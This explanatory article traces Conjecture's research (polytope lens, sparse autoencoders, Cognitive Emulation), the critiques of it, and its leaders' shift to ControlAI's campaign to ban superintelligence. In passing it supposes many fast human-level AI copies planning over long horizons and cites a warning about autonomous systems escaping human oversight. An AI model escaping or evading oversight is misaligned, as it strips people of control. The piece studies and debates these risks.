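# Conjecture's move from alignment research to campaigning through ControlAI

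## What did Conjecture research, and how did its research change?

Conjecture was a London company that researched AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in late 2021 and announced it publicly in April 2022. They focused on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Over the next four years the company moved from interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, to a design approach it called Cognitive Emulation. Meanwhile, its leaders put growing effort into ControlAI, a campaigning group led by Andrea Miotti, formerly Conjecture's head of strategy and governance. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down.

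Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, an online research community that had built and released large open-source language models since 2020. In the launch post, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, Conjecture (2022) explained that they chose to form a company because investors could supply money quickly, and a firm with many willing investors could pick those who supported its mission. It raised roughly $10 million in 2022, and the founders kept complete control. The backers included former GitHub head Nat Friedman, Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried. Conjecture had not settled on a product. It told readers of the forum LessWrong that it might sell access to models, interpretability tools or something else, and that it did not intend to push the frontier of AI capabilities.

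Conjecture's first research plan had three parts. The first was conceptual work on language models, which treated a system like GPT as a simulator of many possible characters and texts, with no single goal of its own. The second was a history and philosophy of alignment research. The third was interpretability work that could scale to models with billions of parameters, and it produced most of Conjecture's technical results.

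### The polytope lens

A neural network passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through layers of simple units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT-2 that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

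Many researchers look at directions instead of single neurons, because a particular mixture of neurons may represent a feature that no single neuron does. This works well as long as the network has no more features than neurons. With more features, the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition, and some of them have several meanings again. Black and colleagues raised another problem. If the direction of an activation carries its meaning and the length only its strength, then stretching the activation should not change the meaning. But when they stretched the activation that a picture of a cougar produced in one layer, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

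The problem comes from the rule that switches neurons on and off. In the simplest networks this rule is the ReLU, where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Two neurons and a single input are enough to show its effect, as in f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

| Input | Neurons on | f(x) | Slope | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | neither | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| x between 0 and 1 | the first | x | 1 | 10 |
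| x above 1 | both | 2x − 1 | 2 | 11 |

The neurons divide the number line into three regions, and f is a straight line within each. When an input grows fourfold, from 0.5 to 2, the output grows sixfold, from 0.5 to 3, because the input crosses the boundary at 1 and another neuron becomes active. In a network with many outputs, crossing a boundary can change the outputs' relative sizes as well as their overall size, so the network's label for an image can change from cougar to cheetah.

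In a real network, each neuron in a layer defines a flat boundary in a space of many dimensions, and these boundaries enclose regions called polytopes. Inside each polytope, the whole network reduces to a single linear map plus a constant. This description is exact, unlike the one based on directions, but it is unwieldy because the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The team therefore gave each polytope a code of ones and zeros, as in the table, and measured the distance between two inputs by counting the digits in which their codes differ. Polytopes that share a boundary differ in one digit, so the network processes inputs in them in almost the same way. On this view, a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes.

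The evidence for this view was mixed. If it is right, small neighbourhoods of activations should each have one meaning, and when the team grouped nearby activations, most groups did have a single theme, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Grouping by the codes alone also worked. But the directions the team extracted from a small version of GPT-2 with a standard factorisation method were largely single-meaning too, and the older view predicts that just as well.

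A more telling test compared pairs of images. As predicted, there were more boundaries per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew in layers closer to the output. The prediction about stretching, that boundaries would be dense wherever the network changed its answer, fared worst. The team found boundaries concentrated in a shell between the activation and zero, while many changes of answer happened far out, where boundaries were scarce.

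A commenter on the forum version of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* pointed out that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights, so the geometry is no evidence that polytopes are the right unit for explaining what a network has learned. The image-pair test partly answers this objection. Its effect was absent in an untrained network, so something about the boundaries does come from training. But this finding gives researchers no new way to interpret a network, and Black and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether the gains outweighed the drawbacks.

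### The retrospective of November 2022

Conjecture's leaders soon answered that question themselves. In *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work*, Conjecture (2022) judged the practical use of polytopes "negligible" because the work did not let researchers do anything they could not do before. It wrote that most of the company's efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem".

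The other projects were little more successful. The essay on simulators was popular, but it took months, and experienced researchers who had their own intuitions about language models did not find it helpful. Refine, an incubator for independent alignment researchers, ran a pilot with five people but fell short of its goal of producing radically different research agendas. Conjecture also published its policy for keeping dangerous findings secret, hoping that others would follow, but no other organisation publicly did.

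Some of the trouble came from seeking funding. Senior staff had spent much more time than they expected courting the established funders of alignment work, and for a few months the company had slowed its research by shaping it to be easy for those funders to understand. It had spent too long polishing the polytope paper, partly for the same reason and partly from fear of embarrassment. It now planned to work in short cycles, publish sooner, accept that some of what it published would be "stupid", and concentrate on one unifying agenda. It was also building a product team, because it had concluded that alignment funders could not pay for the growth it wanted and that it should have turned to products and venture capital earlier.

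Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) distinguished between shipping things they liked and making progress on alignment. Ben Pace welcomed this distinction in a comment on the copy they posted on the Alignment Forum. The standard is unusually severe, since the leaders were looking for results of the "woah, that really works" type, and eight months is a short time to find one.

### Sparse autoencoders

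Within weeks, the quicker style of publishing produced what became Conjecture's most widely used piece of interpretability work. In December 2022 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They returned to directions and tested whether a simple method could separate overlapping ones.

*Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023), a walkthrough of the report, gives an example in which the activation for "prince" is 2 × royal + 0.5 × male + 3 × young. A researcher sees only the total and wants to recover the features that make it up. Ordinary algebra cannot do this when there are more possible features than dimensions, but recovery can become possible if only a few features are present at a time and none in a negative amount.

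A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to do this unmixing. It takes in an activation y and computes a longer list of ingredient amounts, c = ReLU(Wy + b). It then rebuilds the activation as Dc, where each column of the matrix D is one learned feature. Training adjusts W, b and D so as to minimise

reconstruction error + α × (sum of the amounts in c).

The error term penalizes inaccurate copies, and the other term penalizes every ingredient used. The number α sets the weight of the second penalty. If α is too low, the autoencoder copies well but mixes too many ingredients, and if it is too high, the autoencoder uses none.

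No one knows the true features of a language model, so the team first tested the autoencoder on artificial data built from features they had chosen. They drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and mixed about five of them at a time, some more often than others and some tending to occur together, into roughly 15 million artificial activations. Then they trained the autoencoder on the mixtures alone. For each true direction, they found the most similar learned feature, and they averaged these similarities. With α between about 0.03 and 0.3, the autoencoder recovered the original directions almost completely, even when it had up to eight times as many learned features as there were true ones. This surprised the team a little, because a network could in principle have reconstructed the data well using the wrong features.

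The results were less clear on a small but real language model with 31 million parameters. Autoencoders of different sizes often learned different features, so the team could not tell whether they had found the model's own features or just a set that fitted. One indicator suggested that the model had more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. If that ratio held, separating the features of a frontier model might cost more than training it. In a later review, one co-author regretted publishing the figure because many readers took it more seriously than the evidence allowed. The co-author also suspected that the autoencoders had not been trained for long enough.

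Others developed the method further. *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the artificial-data result in June 2023 with open code, since Conjecture's code was proprietary. By then, the three researchers who produced the original result had left Conjecture. Anthropic applied the technique to a small language model that year, as did Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which Sharkey co-authored. Sparse autoencoders became a popular tool, but *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported that the usual quality scores are broadly similar for trained models and models with random weights. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the features reflect anything the model has learned, which is close to the earlier objection to polytopes.

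### Cognitive Emulation

On 25 February 2023, Conjecture announced a new main line of research in *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal*. Its earlier interpretability research had tried to work out what was happening inside networks that were already trained. The new proposal was to stop building systems that needed this kind of analysis.

Conjecture aimed to build a "bounded" system, one whose builders can say beforehand what it can do and can keep its abilities within roughly the human range. Nobody can do this with ordinary large models. Developers train a network on as much data as they can, and users keep discovering abilities in it long after release, as they did with GPT-3. Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why, and proposed to use as little of it as possible and record where it remained. It compared this to the programming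 language Rust, in which programmers have to mark any code that lacks the usual safety guarantees.

Conjecture used "emulation" to mean that a system should reach its answers by steps a person might take, not that it should copy a brain. Either a neural network or ordinary software could carry out each step. Conjecture wanted machines that were "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It also proposed a check, which was that these systems should be able to replace the people in any safety scheme that relies on people, without much change in how the scheme behaves.

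The proposal contains no worked example, so this one is invented. Suppose a company wants to check a supplier's contract against its purchasing rules. The usual approach is to give both documents to one large model and ask for a verdict. A system in the spirit of Cognitive Emulation might use a small language model to pick out the payment terms, ordinary code to look up the rule that applies, another piece of code to compare the two, and a language model again to write the explanation. A supervisor could read the output of each step and trace a wrong verdict to the step that caused it. No component would have abilities beyond those its job requires.

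This approach differs from aligning a large model after training, where the developer accepts whatever abilities training has produced and tries to shape how the model uses them. Conjecture wanted to limit the abilities themselves. It said explicitly that the result would not be an aligned superintelligence that people could leave unsupervised. A careless or malicious user could still do great harm with it. Conjecture hoped that safely bounded, human-level systems could speed up the research needed to align stronger ones. It conceded that this was a slower way to reach general AI, and compared it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that needed a great deal of custom human work but was far weaker than AlphaZero, which was in some sense simpler.

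Conjecture did not explain how to build such a system, saying that other developers were racing towards powerful AI and might use the details. One reader asked for a concrete research path. Others wanted to know whether the system would compete with ordinary deep learning and, if not, why anyone would adopt it. Another objected that splitting a system into components does not in itself make it interpretable or easy to correct, and that someone would have to show that a particular design has these properties. One defender thought that, in a field with no working solution, a proposal that was "not obviously bad, and really different" deserved credit.

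The sharpest objection came from an amateur chess player. He wrote that he thought a few moves ahead, but that most of his skill was an opaque sense of which moves looked good, which he had trained through puzzles and games and could not put into words. AlphaZero seemed to him to play in the same way. If human skill works like this, a machine that is good at chess for human reasons still contains a lot of Magic, and breaking the task into readable steps only moves the Magic elsewhere. Conjecture had partly conceded this in a footnote, where it counted much human intuition as Magic. The proposal therefore depends on how much useful work people do in steps that they could write down. That may be most of the work in contract checking, but it is much less clear for scientific research, which was what Conjecture wanted the systems for.

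Limiting each system to human-level ability also does not limit what many of them can do together. Another commenter observed that many copies of a human-level system, running much faster than people, could amount to a small civilisation with thousands of years to plan.

Conjecture released its first product, a transcription service called Verbalize, in early 2023, when by an outside estimate about a third of its staff worked on products. A transcription model can show that a company can ship software, but not that its builders can predict the limits of a general reasoning system. Later marketing, titled *Cognitive Emulation*, came closer to the proposal. It described language models trained for specific, predictable tasks, systems that were built from components and used such models "sparingly", and automated office workflows that would lead step by step to harder ones. In December 2024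 the company published a roadmap for what it now called "cognitive software". A real test of the idea would require stating in advance what a composed system could not do, then trying hard to make it do that.

### The critique of June 2023

In June 2023 two anonymous authors, one of them a technical researcher with more than four years in AI safety, published a long assessment of the company, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They criticized Conjecture's honesty and outreach, and argued that its research was poor. They rated its output below the average machine learning conference paper and thought that all of it together would make a workshop paper at best. They found hypotheses without clear evidence, evidence that looked cherry-picked, and no statement of how confident the researchers were. They could hardly assess Cognitive Emulation because Conjecture was withholding the plan.

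In its reply, Conjecture called the document "a hit piece" and declined to answer line by line, but it conceded that its research output had been weak and said it had already acknowledged this publicly. A commenter with no stake in the company defended the research more fully. He wrote that Conjecture had been unhappy with the slow polytope project and had switched to sprints of about two weeks, writing up each result as preliminary and moving on if it did not look promising. He argued that most attempts in this kind of research fail and one success makes up for the rest, so it made no sense to judge the write-ups as if they were conference papers. He added that the sparse coding work had already led some independent researchers to change direction.

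The critics answered that $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to spend on speculation, and another commenter asked why this team in particular should be expected to succeed. Later events supported the defence on one point. The sparse autoencoder report was the kind of rough, quick write-up that the critics considered substandard, but two groups built on it within months. Its author estimated that it brought that line of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months, which is respectable for a short project.

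But Conjecture had stopped doing this research by the time it proved useful, and the critique is stronger on this point. The staff had grown from four in late 2021 to at least 22, most of whom joined in 2022, before the company settled on a research direction. The critics warned that hiring quickly would make it harder to change direction. Conjecture did change direction, and many of its interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left afterward. The two people who wrote the simulators essay under the name janus had already left in late 2022. The commenter who defended the research thought that only about eight people had worked on the public output.

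The critics also reported that Conjecture had tried to raise another round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety, to grow as an alignment research organisation. The round largely failed, and the company turned more towards venture capital. It then needed products that would satisfy investors who, as far as the critics knew, mostly had little interest in alignment. In its reply, Conjecture did not explain how it would balance alignment research with investors' demands. It told the critics that anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence.

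## Why did Conjecture's leaders turn to campaigning?

Leahy and Alfour were calling for a ban on superintelligence by June 2023, almost three years before Leahy left Conjecture to campaign full-time. For most of those years they did both research and politics. They made largely the same case for a ban throughout, while Conjecture's prospects changed a good deal.

### From a six-month pause to a ban

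In early 2023 Leahy was still mostly presenting a technical plan. That spring Gus Docker interviewed him for the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. They discussed GPT-4, Cognitive Emulation and how to align superintelligence, according to The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that rebroadcast the interview. But Leahy already had doubts about interpretability research. In a talk at MIT in March, he argued that it faced serious barriers to making very powerful AI safe, and that by default it would probably do more harm than good.

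Much of Leahy's alarm came from the difficulty of predicting what AI models will be able to do. Researchers can predict quite well how a model's training loss, its average error on its training task, will fall as they make the model larger. But they cannot tell from the loss which abilities the model will gain, or when. Leahy made this argument on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, according to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a digest of his interviews and essays. In 2023 he said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that he saw no obvious obstacle to further progress except engineering. He also said there that slowing down could give safety researchers more time, and he encouraged listeners to contact their representatives. So at this stage he wanted political action partly to help research.

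In March that year he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In remarks at the House of Lords the same year, he proposed a cap on the computing power used in any one training run, legal liability for developers as well as users, and a tested ability to shut down powerful systems already in use.

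Conjecture went further in June 2023, in its reply to the anonymous critics of its research. The critics had accused Leahy of speeding up the AI race through EleutherAI, whose members went on to help start the AI company Stability AI. Conjecture's executives answered that the critics were blaming the wrong people. They wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence "because they want to", not because investors demanded it. They argued that without a solution to alignment, the reasonable course for any organisation was to stop, so anyone who cared about the race should push for a ban and "strongly oppose the organizations trying to build it". The critics reasonably replied that they were worried about the big labs too, but that this did not settle their concerns about Conjecture. The call for a ban was made in self-defence and was hardly a worked-out strategy, but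 Leahy and Alfour soon showed that they meant it.

In October 2023, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) described conversations about pauses with AI safety researchers, investors, business peers and politicians. Leahy and Alfour wrote that too many of these people agreed with them in private that stopping progress towards human-level AI would be best, but thought it was not feasible and so argued for something that was. These people believed that if they asked for too much, politicians would take them less seriously on the feasible measures. They would therefore choose their words tactically and avoid only outright lies. Leahy and Alfour considered this lying too, because it leaves listeners with a false idea of what the speaker believes.

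Some readers objected that leaving something out is not a lie. One pointed out that witnesses in court swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth, so the two must be different. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up to the October post, called such answers disappointing.

Only four months later, Leahy sounded more hopeful about research. In Conjecture's second-anniversary letter, of February 2024, he wrote that he had "never been so certain" of a path forward. Nobody had a solution to alignment, he said, but the company was working on a narrower problem he called control, which meant building systems that do exactly what their users tell them, within known limits. After "many months of dead ends", Conjecture was "all in" on an approach called Cognitive Emulation. It had its first enterprise customers, and Leahy promised systems that could carry out ten simple tasks in order, every time.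 He mentioned advising politicians as one achievement among many and did not call for a ban. This suggests that he did not go into politics in 2023 out of despair about his own company's research.

The two efforts remained closely linked in 2024. In October Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi published *The Compendium*, which brought together their arguments about the race to build human-level AI and what people would have to do to avoid catastrophe. In December Leahy and a co-author published Conjecture's roadmap for "cognitive software". In it they argued for building AI with ordinary engineering discipline, using specifications, modules and tests, and also accused AI firms of lobbying against rules that would make them liable for harm.

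By 2025 Leahy was asking for more than he had in 2023. In parliamentary testimony that year, he urged governments first to prevent superintelligence, both at home and internationally, and then to regulate related technologies. In 2026 he called for an international prohibition with monitoring, and suggested governments could enforce it through data centres and the few companies that supply advanced chips. He said superintelligence did not yet exist, but that once it did, a government could not reliably regain control. His demands had also narrowed in one respect. ControlAI does not support a moratorium on AI data centres, because that would not address the risk of extinction.

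### Does the argument hold?

Put together, these statements make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody will solve alignment before companies are able to build superintelligence.
2. The companies are building it because they want to, so they will not stop of their own accord.
3. The people who understand the danger have not told lawmakers and the public plainly that development should stop.
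4. Informing lawmakers therefore does more to prevent extinction than further research does.

The claim that nobody will solve alignment in time depends on how fast AI advances and how fast alignment research does. In a 2022 interview Leahy gave a substantial probability to human-level AI within five years, though he stressed that the estimate was uncertain and depended on definitions. Conjecture had seen at first hand how slow alignment research could be, but it was a young company with an inexperienced team, so its dead ends are weak evidence of what the whole field can do. Leahy makes a better argument when he says that if nobody can predict what a larger model will do, the people who expect a safe outcome should have to explain why. This supports only the weaker claim that nobody can show alignment will be solved in time. That claim is much easier to accept and may be enough to justify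 a ban, but it gives less reason to leave research, because research is worth most when nobody knows whether it will succeed.

Conjecture's evidence about the companies' motives was mixed. In June 2023 it pointed out that OpenAI and DeepMind had committed in writing to building human-level AI, and that none of the leaders of the three labs had signed the letter calling for a pause. Both facts suggest that the companies wanted to go ahead. But Conjecture also quoted a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", which suggests that Anthropic was afraid of losing a race. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that the incentives on each developer were real and that governments could help solve the resulting coordination problem, but he insisted that developers could still choose to stop.

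The case for a ban holds whatever the companies' motive. If they want superintelligence for its own sake, only a binding rule will stop them, and if each is afraid of the others, a binding rule lets them all stop at once. Motive matters more for voluntary promises, because a frightened company might keep one as long as its rivals did, while a company that wants superintelligence for its own sake would look for a way out.

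The public record partly contradicts the complaint about honesty. In May 2023, five months before Leahy and Alfour's post, hundreds of people signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy* lists Leahy among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Experts had therefore already told the public about the danger. Leahy and Alfour could still complain that many people who privately wanted development to stop were publicly asking for something milder. Their evidence was their own conversations, so outsiders cannot tell how common this was.

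It is also hard to say when a moderate proposal becomes a lie. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ agreed that people who hide their full beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else, but the talk of lying and cowardice seemed "off" to her. She had once made a similar complaint herself, and became more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington. An official who drafts a reporting rule has not claimed that the rule is sufficient. The charge of lying fits much better when a lawmaker asks what the official thinks should happen and the official evades the question.

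*You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* gives another argument against tactical speech. The Overton window is the range of positions that the public and politicians will take seriously at a given time, and people who soften their message hope to move it step by step. To do this reliably, they would have to predict how a whole society will respond to what they say, and how others will respond to that response. The essay treats such predictions as forecasts about a complex system, which people should test like any other forecast. This supports Leahy and Alfour's advice to speak plainly, since people have little to gain from shading the truth if they can't predict the effects. But the same doubt applies to any confident prediction that plain speech will produce a ban.

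The last step in the argument, that persuading lawmakers does more than research, has the least evidence behind it. Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* counts more than 200 parliamentarians briefed in little more than a year, and in September 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. Lawmakers will evidently listen, and a few will act. But showing that this does more than research would also require estimates of how likely an enforceable international ban is and what the same people could have achieved in a laboratory. Leahy wants to hurry because a ban has to come before superintelligence, but so does an alignment method. And if a ban only delays superintelligence, someone still has to do the research that the delay was meant to allow.

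The argument is stronger when applied to particular people. By 2026 Leahy had years of practice explaining AI risk on television and to governments, while his company's research had produced few results that others could use. Politics could well be the better choice for him, even if it is not for a productive alignment researcher.

### Who founded ControlAI, and who pays for it?

The link between the two organisations begins with Miotti. Wikipedia's *Draft:ControlAI*, still awaiting review in spring 2026, names Miotti alone as ControlAI's founder, and ControlAI's *About Us* lists Miotti as founder and chief executive. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* says instead that Leahy co-founded the group in November 2023 and became an adviser, but that entry rests on one source, which a language model checked. ControlAI's own profile of Leahy credits him with founding EleutherAI and Conjecture, but not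 ControlAI. The better evidence favours Miotti as sole founder, although Leahy was involved very early and was already working with ControlAI to call for a pause around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

Others also moved between the two organisations. Shimi, who ran Conjecture's Refine incubator in 2022, later appeared on ControlAI's staff page as a policy researcher. Leahy, Alfour and Miotti also helped write *The Compendium*, so the same small group was writing the arguments that both organisations used.

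The two organisations were quite different legally. Conjecture was an ordinary for-profit company. Its critics believed in mid-2023 that the founders held most of the votes and venture capital firms owned about a third of the shares. ControlAI has no shareholders. In Britain it is a company limited by guarantee, a common form for nonprofits, whose members promise to pay a fixed and usually very small sum if the company fails. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation, named after a section of the tax code. Such groups can lobby much more freely than charities and do not have to publish their donors' names, but their donors get no tax deduction.

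This last rule makes the money hard to trace. One of the few public figures comes from Germany, where ControlAI registered as a lobbyist in January 2026 from an address in Washington. In its entry in the lobby register of the Bundestag (2026), the German parliament, ControlAI reported donations of between €110,001 and €120,000 for February to December 2025. A donor called Secure Future Research gave all or nearly all of it, with no conditions on how ControlAI could spend it. The entry does not identify the people behind that donor. The donations could not have paid the nine people listed on ControlAI's staff page for a year, so most of the group's income must have come through other channels, perhaps the British company. ControlAI does not name Conjecture as a source of funds in the register or in its description of itself. The two organisations clearly shared people and ideas, but it is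 not public whether they also shared money.

### The announcement of March 2026

According to Wikipedia, Leahy published a retrospective in March 2026 announcing that Conjecture was ending and that he was joining ControlAI as its US Director. He had advised the group until then. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* lists his title as US Executive Director and his subject as policy on superintelligence.

*Lessons from Connor Leahy* draws commercial and political lessons from this ending. The digest presents Conjecture's 2025 change of product as a case of tight funding and competition pulling a safety company away from its research. It also says Leahy thought that technology had outrun the institutions that should govern it, and that he wanted to work on those institutions. These are a third party's summaries, and they don't establish how much each reason mattered.

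A sceptic could argue that Conjecture's leaders turned to campaigning only because they had run out of results and money. Several facts fit this explanation. The company had judged its first year of research harshly, its attempt to raise money from safety-minded investors had largely failed, and many of its interpretability researchers had left. By February 2024 it had 20 employees, slightly fewer than in mid-2023, so its rapid growth was over. In December 2024 it was publishing tutorials on building simple games with Tactics, its tool for developers, work far removed from aligning superintelligence.

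The dates count against the simplest version of this story. Leahy and Alfour called for a ban four months after they announced Cognitive Emulation and eight months before Leahy said he was surer of Cognitive Emulation than ever. ControlAI also dates from this hopeful period. But the call came after the 2022 retrospective and the failed funding round, so earlier disappointments may well have shaped it. The two explanations are also hard to separate in principle, because people who try and fail to solve alignment have both a practical reason to look for other work and some evidence that alignment is hard.

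Commercial interest is another possible motive. Conjecture was selling AI with known limits, and a ban on superintelligence would have held back its largest competitors without restricting its own products. *Our Story*, a page on Conjecture's website, compared large language models to aircraft engines and the company's product to the aeroplane, a controllable system built around the engine. Leahy could therefore sell bounded AI and ask governments to forbid superintelligence without contradicting himself. But unless he believes the argument for a ban, it is hard to explain why he kept campaigning for one, and took a full-time job doing so, after Conjecture began winding down.

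The stall in research and funding explains the timing of Leahy's move much better than it explains his views. He had held those views for almost three years while running a company, and in February 2024 he clearly expected to keep running it. If Conjecture had found enough customers for Cognitive Emulation, he would probably have continued to run the company while holding the same views.

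## What has ControlAI done, and what have critics objected to?

ControlAI dates its founding to October 2023. By mid-2024 it had run three short campaigns, one around the first AI Safety Summit, one on the European Union's AI Act and one against deepfakes. Since the end of 2024 it has worked only on the risk of extinction from superintelligence, mostly by briefing lawmakers one at a time. Critics of the early campaigns mainly questioned ControlAI's honesty, while critics of the later work have mostly doubted that it achieves much.

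### The summit campaign

The British government held the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. ControlAI used the occasion to attack responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company commits to adding safeguards or stopping when its models reach stated levels of danger. Leahy said that these policies let politicians go home and claim they had done something, but that "the actual policy is nothing". He also accused AI companies of trying to "capture the summit" so that they could keep racing without regulation.

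A forum commenter thought several of ControlAI's claims were misleading. He had no settled view on responsible scaling policies, and he disclosed that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, supported his employer. His clearest example was a banner on ControlAI's X account that showed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with the words "There's a one in four chance AI causes human extinction." Amodei had given a 10 to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation". The banner used the top of his range and changed a catastrophe, which people might survive, to extinction. The commenter thought "one in six" and "global catastrophe" would have been fairer.

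ControlAI had also written that companies could drop their policies if they thought a rival might beat them. Anthropic's policy did have an exception, but only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have to consult governments before using it. The commenter added that Anthropic hoped governments would turn such policies into regulation, so it was hardly clear that the company was promoting them to avoid regulation.

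ControlAI could have made a good argument without changing what Amodei said. A responsible scaling policy is a company's promise to itself, and no outside body could force Anthropic to keep it. The banner is especially hard to defend by Leahy and Alfour's own strict standard of honesty.

### The deepfakes campaign

In its deepfakes campaign, ControlAI called for legislation. It warned on the campaign's web page that anyone with internet access could imitate a person using one photo or ten seconds of speech, and that people used deepfakes for fraud, harassment and sexual abuse.

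Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, later called the campaign misleading. He thought it exaggerated the problem with "extremely cherry-picked statistics". He also guessed that ControlAI had run it in bad faith, because its leaders mostly wanted to slow AI down. He argued that if there were no risk of extinction, substantial regulation of AI to stop deepfakes would obviously do more harm than good.

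Alfour replied that the page did make arguments, in language meant for the general public, and that a separate report set out the policy case. He asked Habryka which parts of the text overstated the danger, and complained that Habryka had never sent him the cost-benefit argument. But Alfour did not want to repeat the campaign. In the essay that started the exchange, he had written that ControlAI began with short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", and he used the deepfakes campaign as an example of the unfocused work the group had since given up.

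ControlAI's current position is much stricter. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour (2026), says "we solely focus on extinction risk from ASI", meaning superintelligence. If staff spend time on job losses or autonomous weapons, ControlAI counts it as a failure. A footnote calls the deepfakes campaign "a sincere effort" and dates the exclusive focus from the end of 2024, so the 2026 statement does not contradict the campaign. A reader who skipped the footnote, though, could easily think ControlAI had always worked this way.

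Miotti also answered a broader charge, that ControlAI's leaders were "quite consistently deceptive" about extinction risk, with a dated list of their public statements. The list runs from Leahy's address to the House of Lords in September 2023 to an article in *The Spectator* in May 2026, and includes *The Compendium* and testimony to the Canadian parliament. It shows that they did not hide their fear of extinction, but it has no entry between October 2023 and October 2024, when most of the short campaigns took place. Miotti offered the list only as a few examples, so the gap may mean little.

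The list cannot settle Habryka's complaint, which was about why ControlAI ran one particular campaign. ControlAI's leaders may have wanted laws against deepfakes for their own sake and also welcomed anything that slowed AI companies down. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

In October 2024 Miotti published *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan for preventing the development of superintelligence. ControlAI started contacting British parliamentarians that December and published its method in March 2025 as the Direct Institutional Plan. Under this plan, ControlAI designs policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. It then tries to inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and asks each to take a public position.

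ControlAI modelled its work with lawmakers on a sales funnel, in which a company tracks how many people go from each step to the next:

1. A staff member emails a lawmaker who has no connection with ControlAI and asks for a meeting.
2. At the meeting, the staff member explains what superintelligence is and why leading AI researchers fear it.
3. The staff member then asks the lawmaker to sign ControlAI's campaign statement.
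4. The lawmaker speaks or writes about the issue in public. ControlAI counts this only if it had briefed the lawmaker beforehand and the lawmaker mentions extinction risk or preventing superintelligence.
5. Lawmakers hold a debate or propose an amendment or a bill.

Miotti and colleagues argue that clear numbers let even a new graduate see which step needs improving. Their best example is Canada, where one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. Several parliamentary hearings followed, and Miotti and Leahy were among the witnesses.

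The fullest account of the British results comes from lgonza and a co-author. By 5 May 2026, after sixteen months, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three employees worked on British lawmakers and had held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the signatories probably signed without a briefing, for example by email.

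By August, ControlAI reported on its *Superintelligent AI* page that it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and had more than 30 Canadian supporters. It still gave the number of British supporters as "over 125", so the number of signatures there had hardly grown since May.

The statement notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction risk, and asserts that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but does not ask for a ban. A lawmaker who wanted only safety tests and licences could sign it, so the 125 signatures don't show how many lawmakers would support prohibiting superintelligence.

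ControlAI also takes credit for prompting two debates in the House of Lords, the unelected chamber, in January 2026. In the first, Lord Fairfax asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI controllable, and cited a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that might escape human oversight (official record, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the second, one speaker cited the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos, as a precedent for agreeing on rules long before a technology arrives (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

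In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues proposed an amendment, NC12, to a government bill on cyber security. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, for instance if an AI system threatened large-scale harm to human life. It would also require the government to report on what might cause such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* confirms that the group worked on it with Sobel. As of May, the House of Commons had not considered it.

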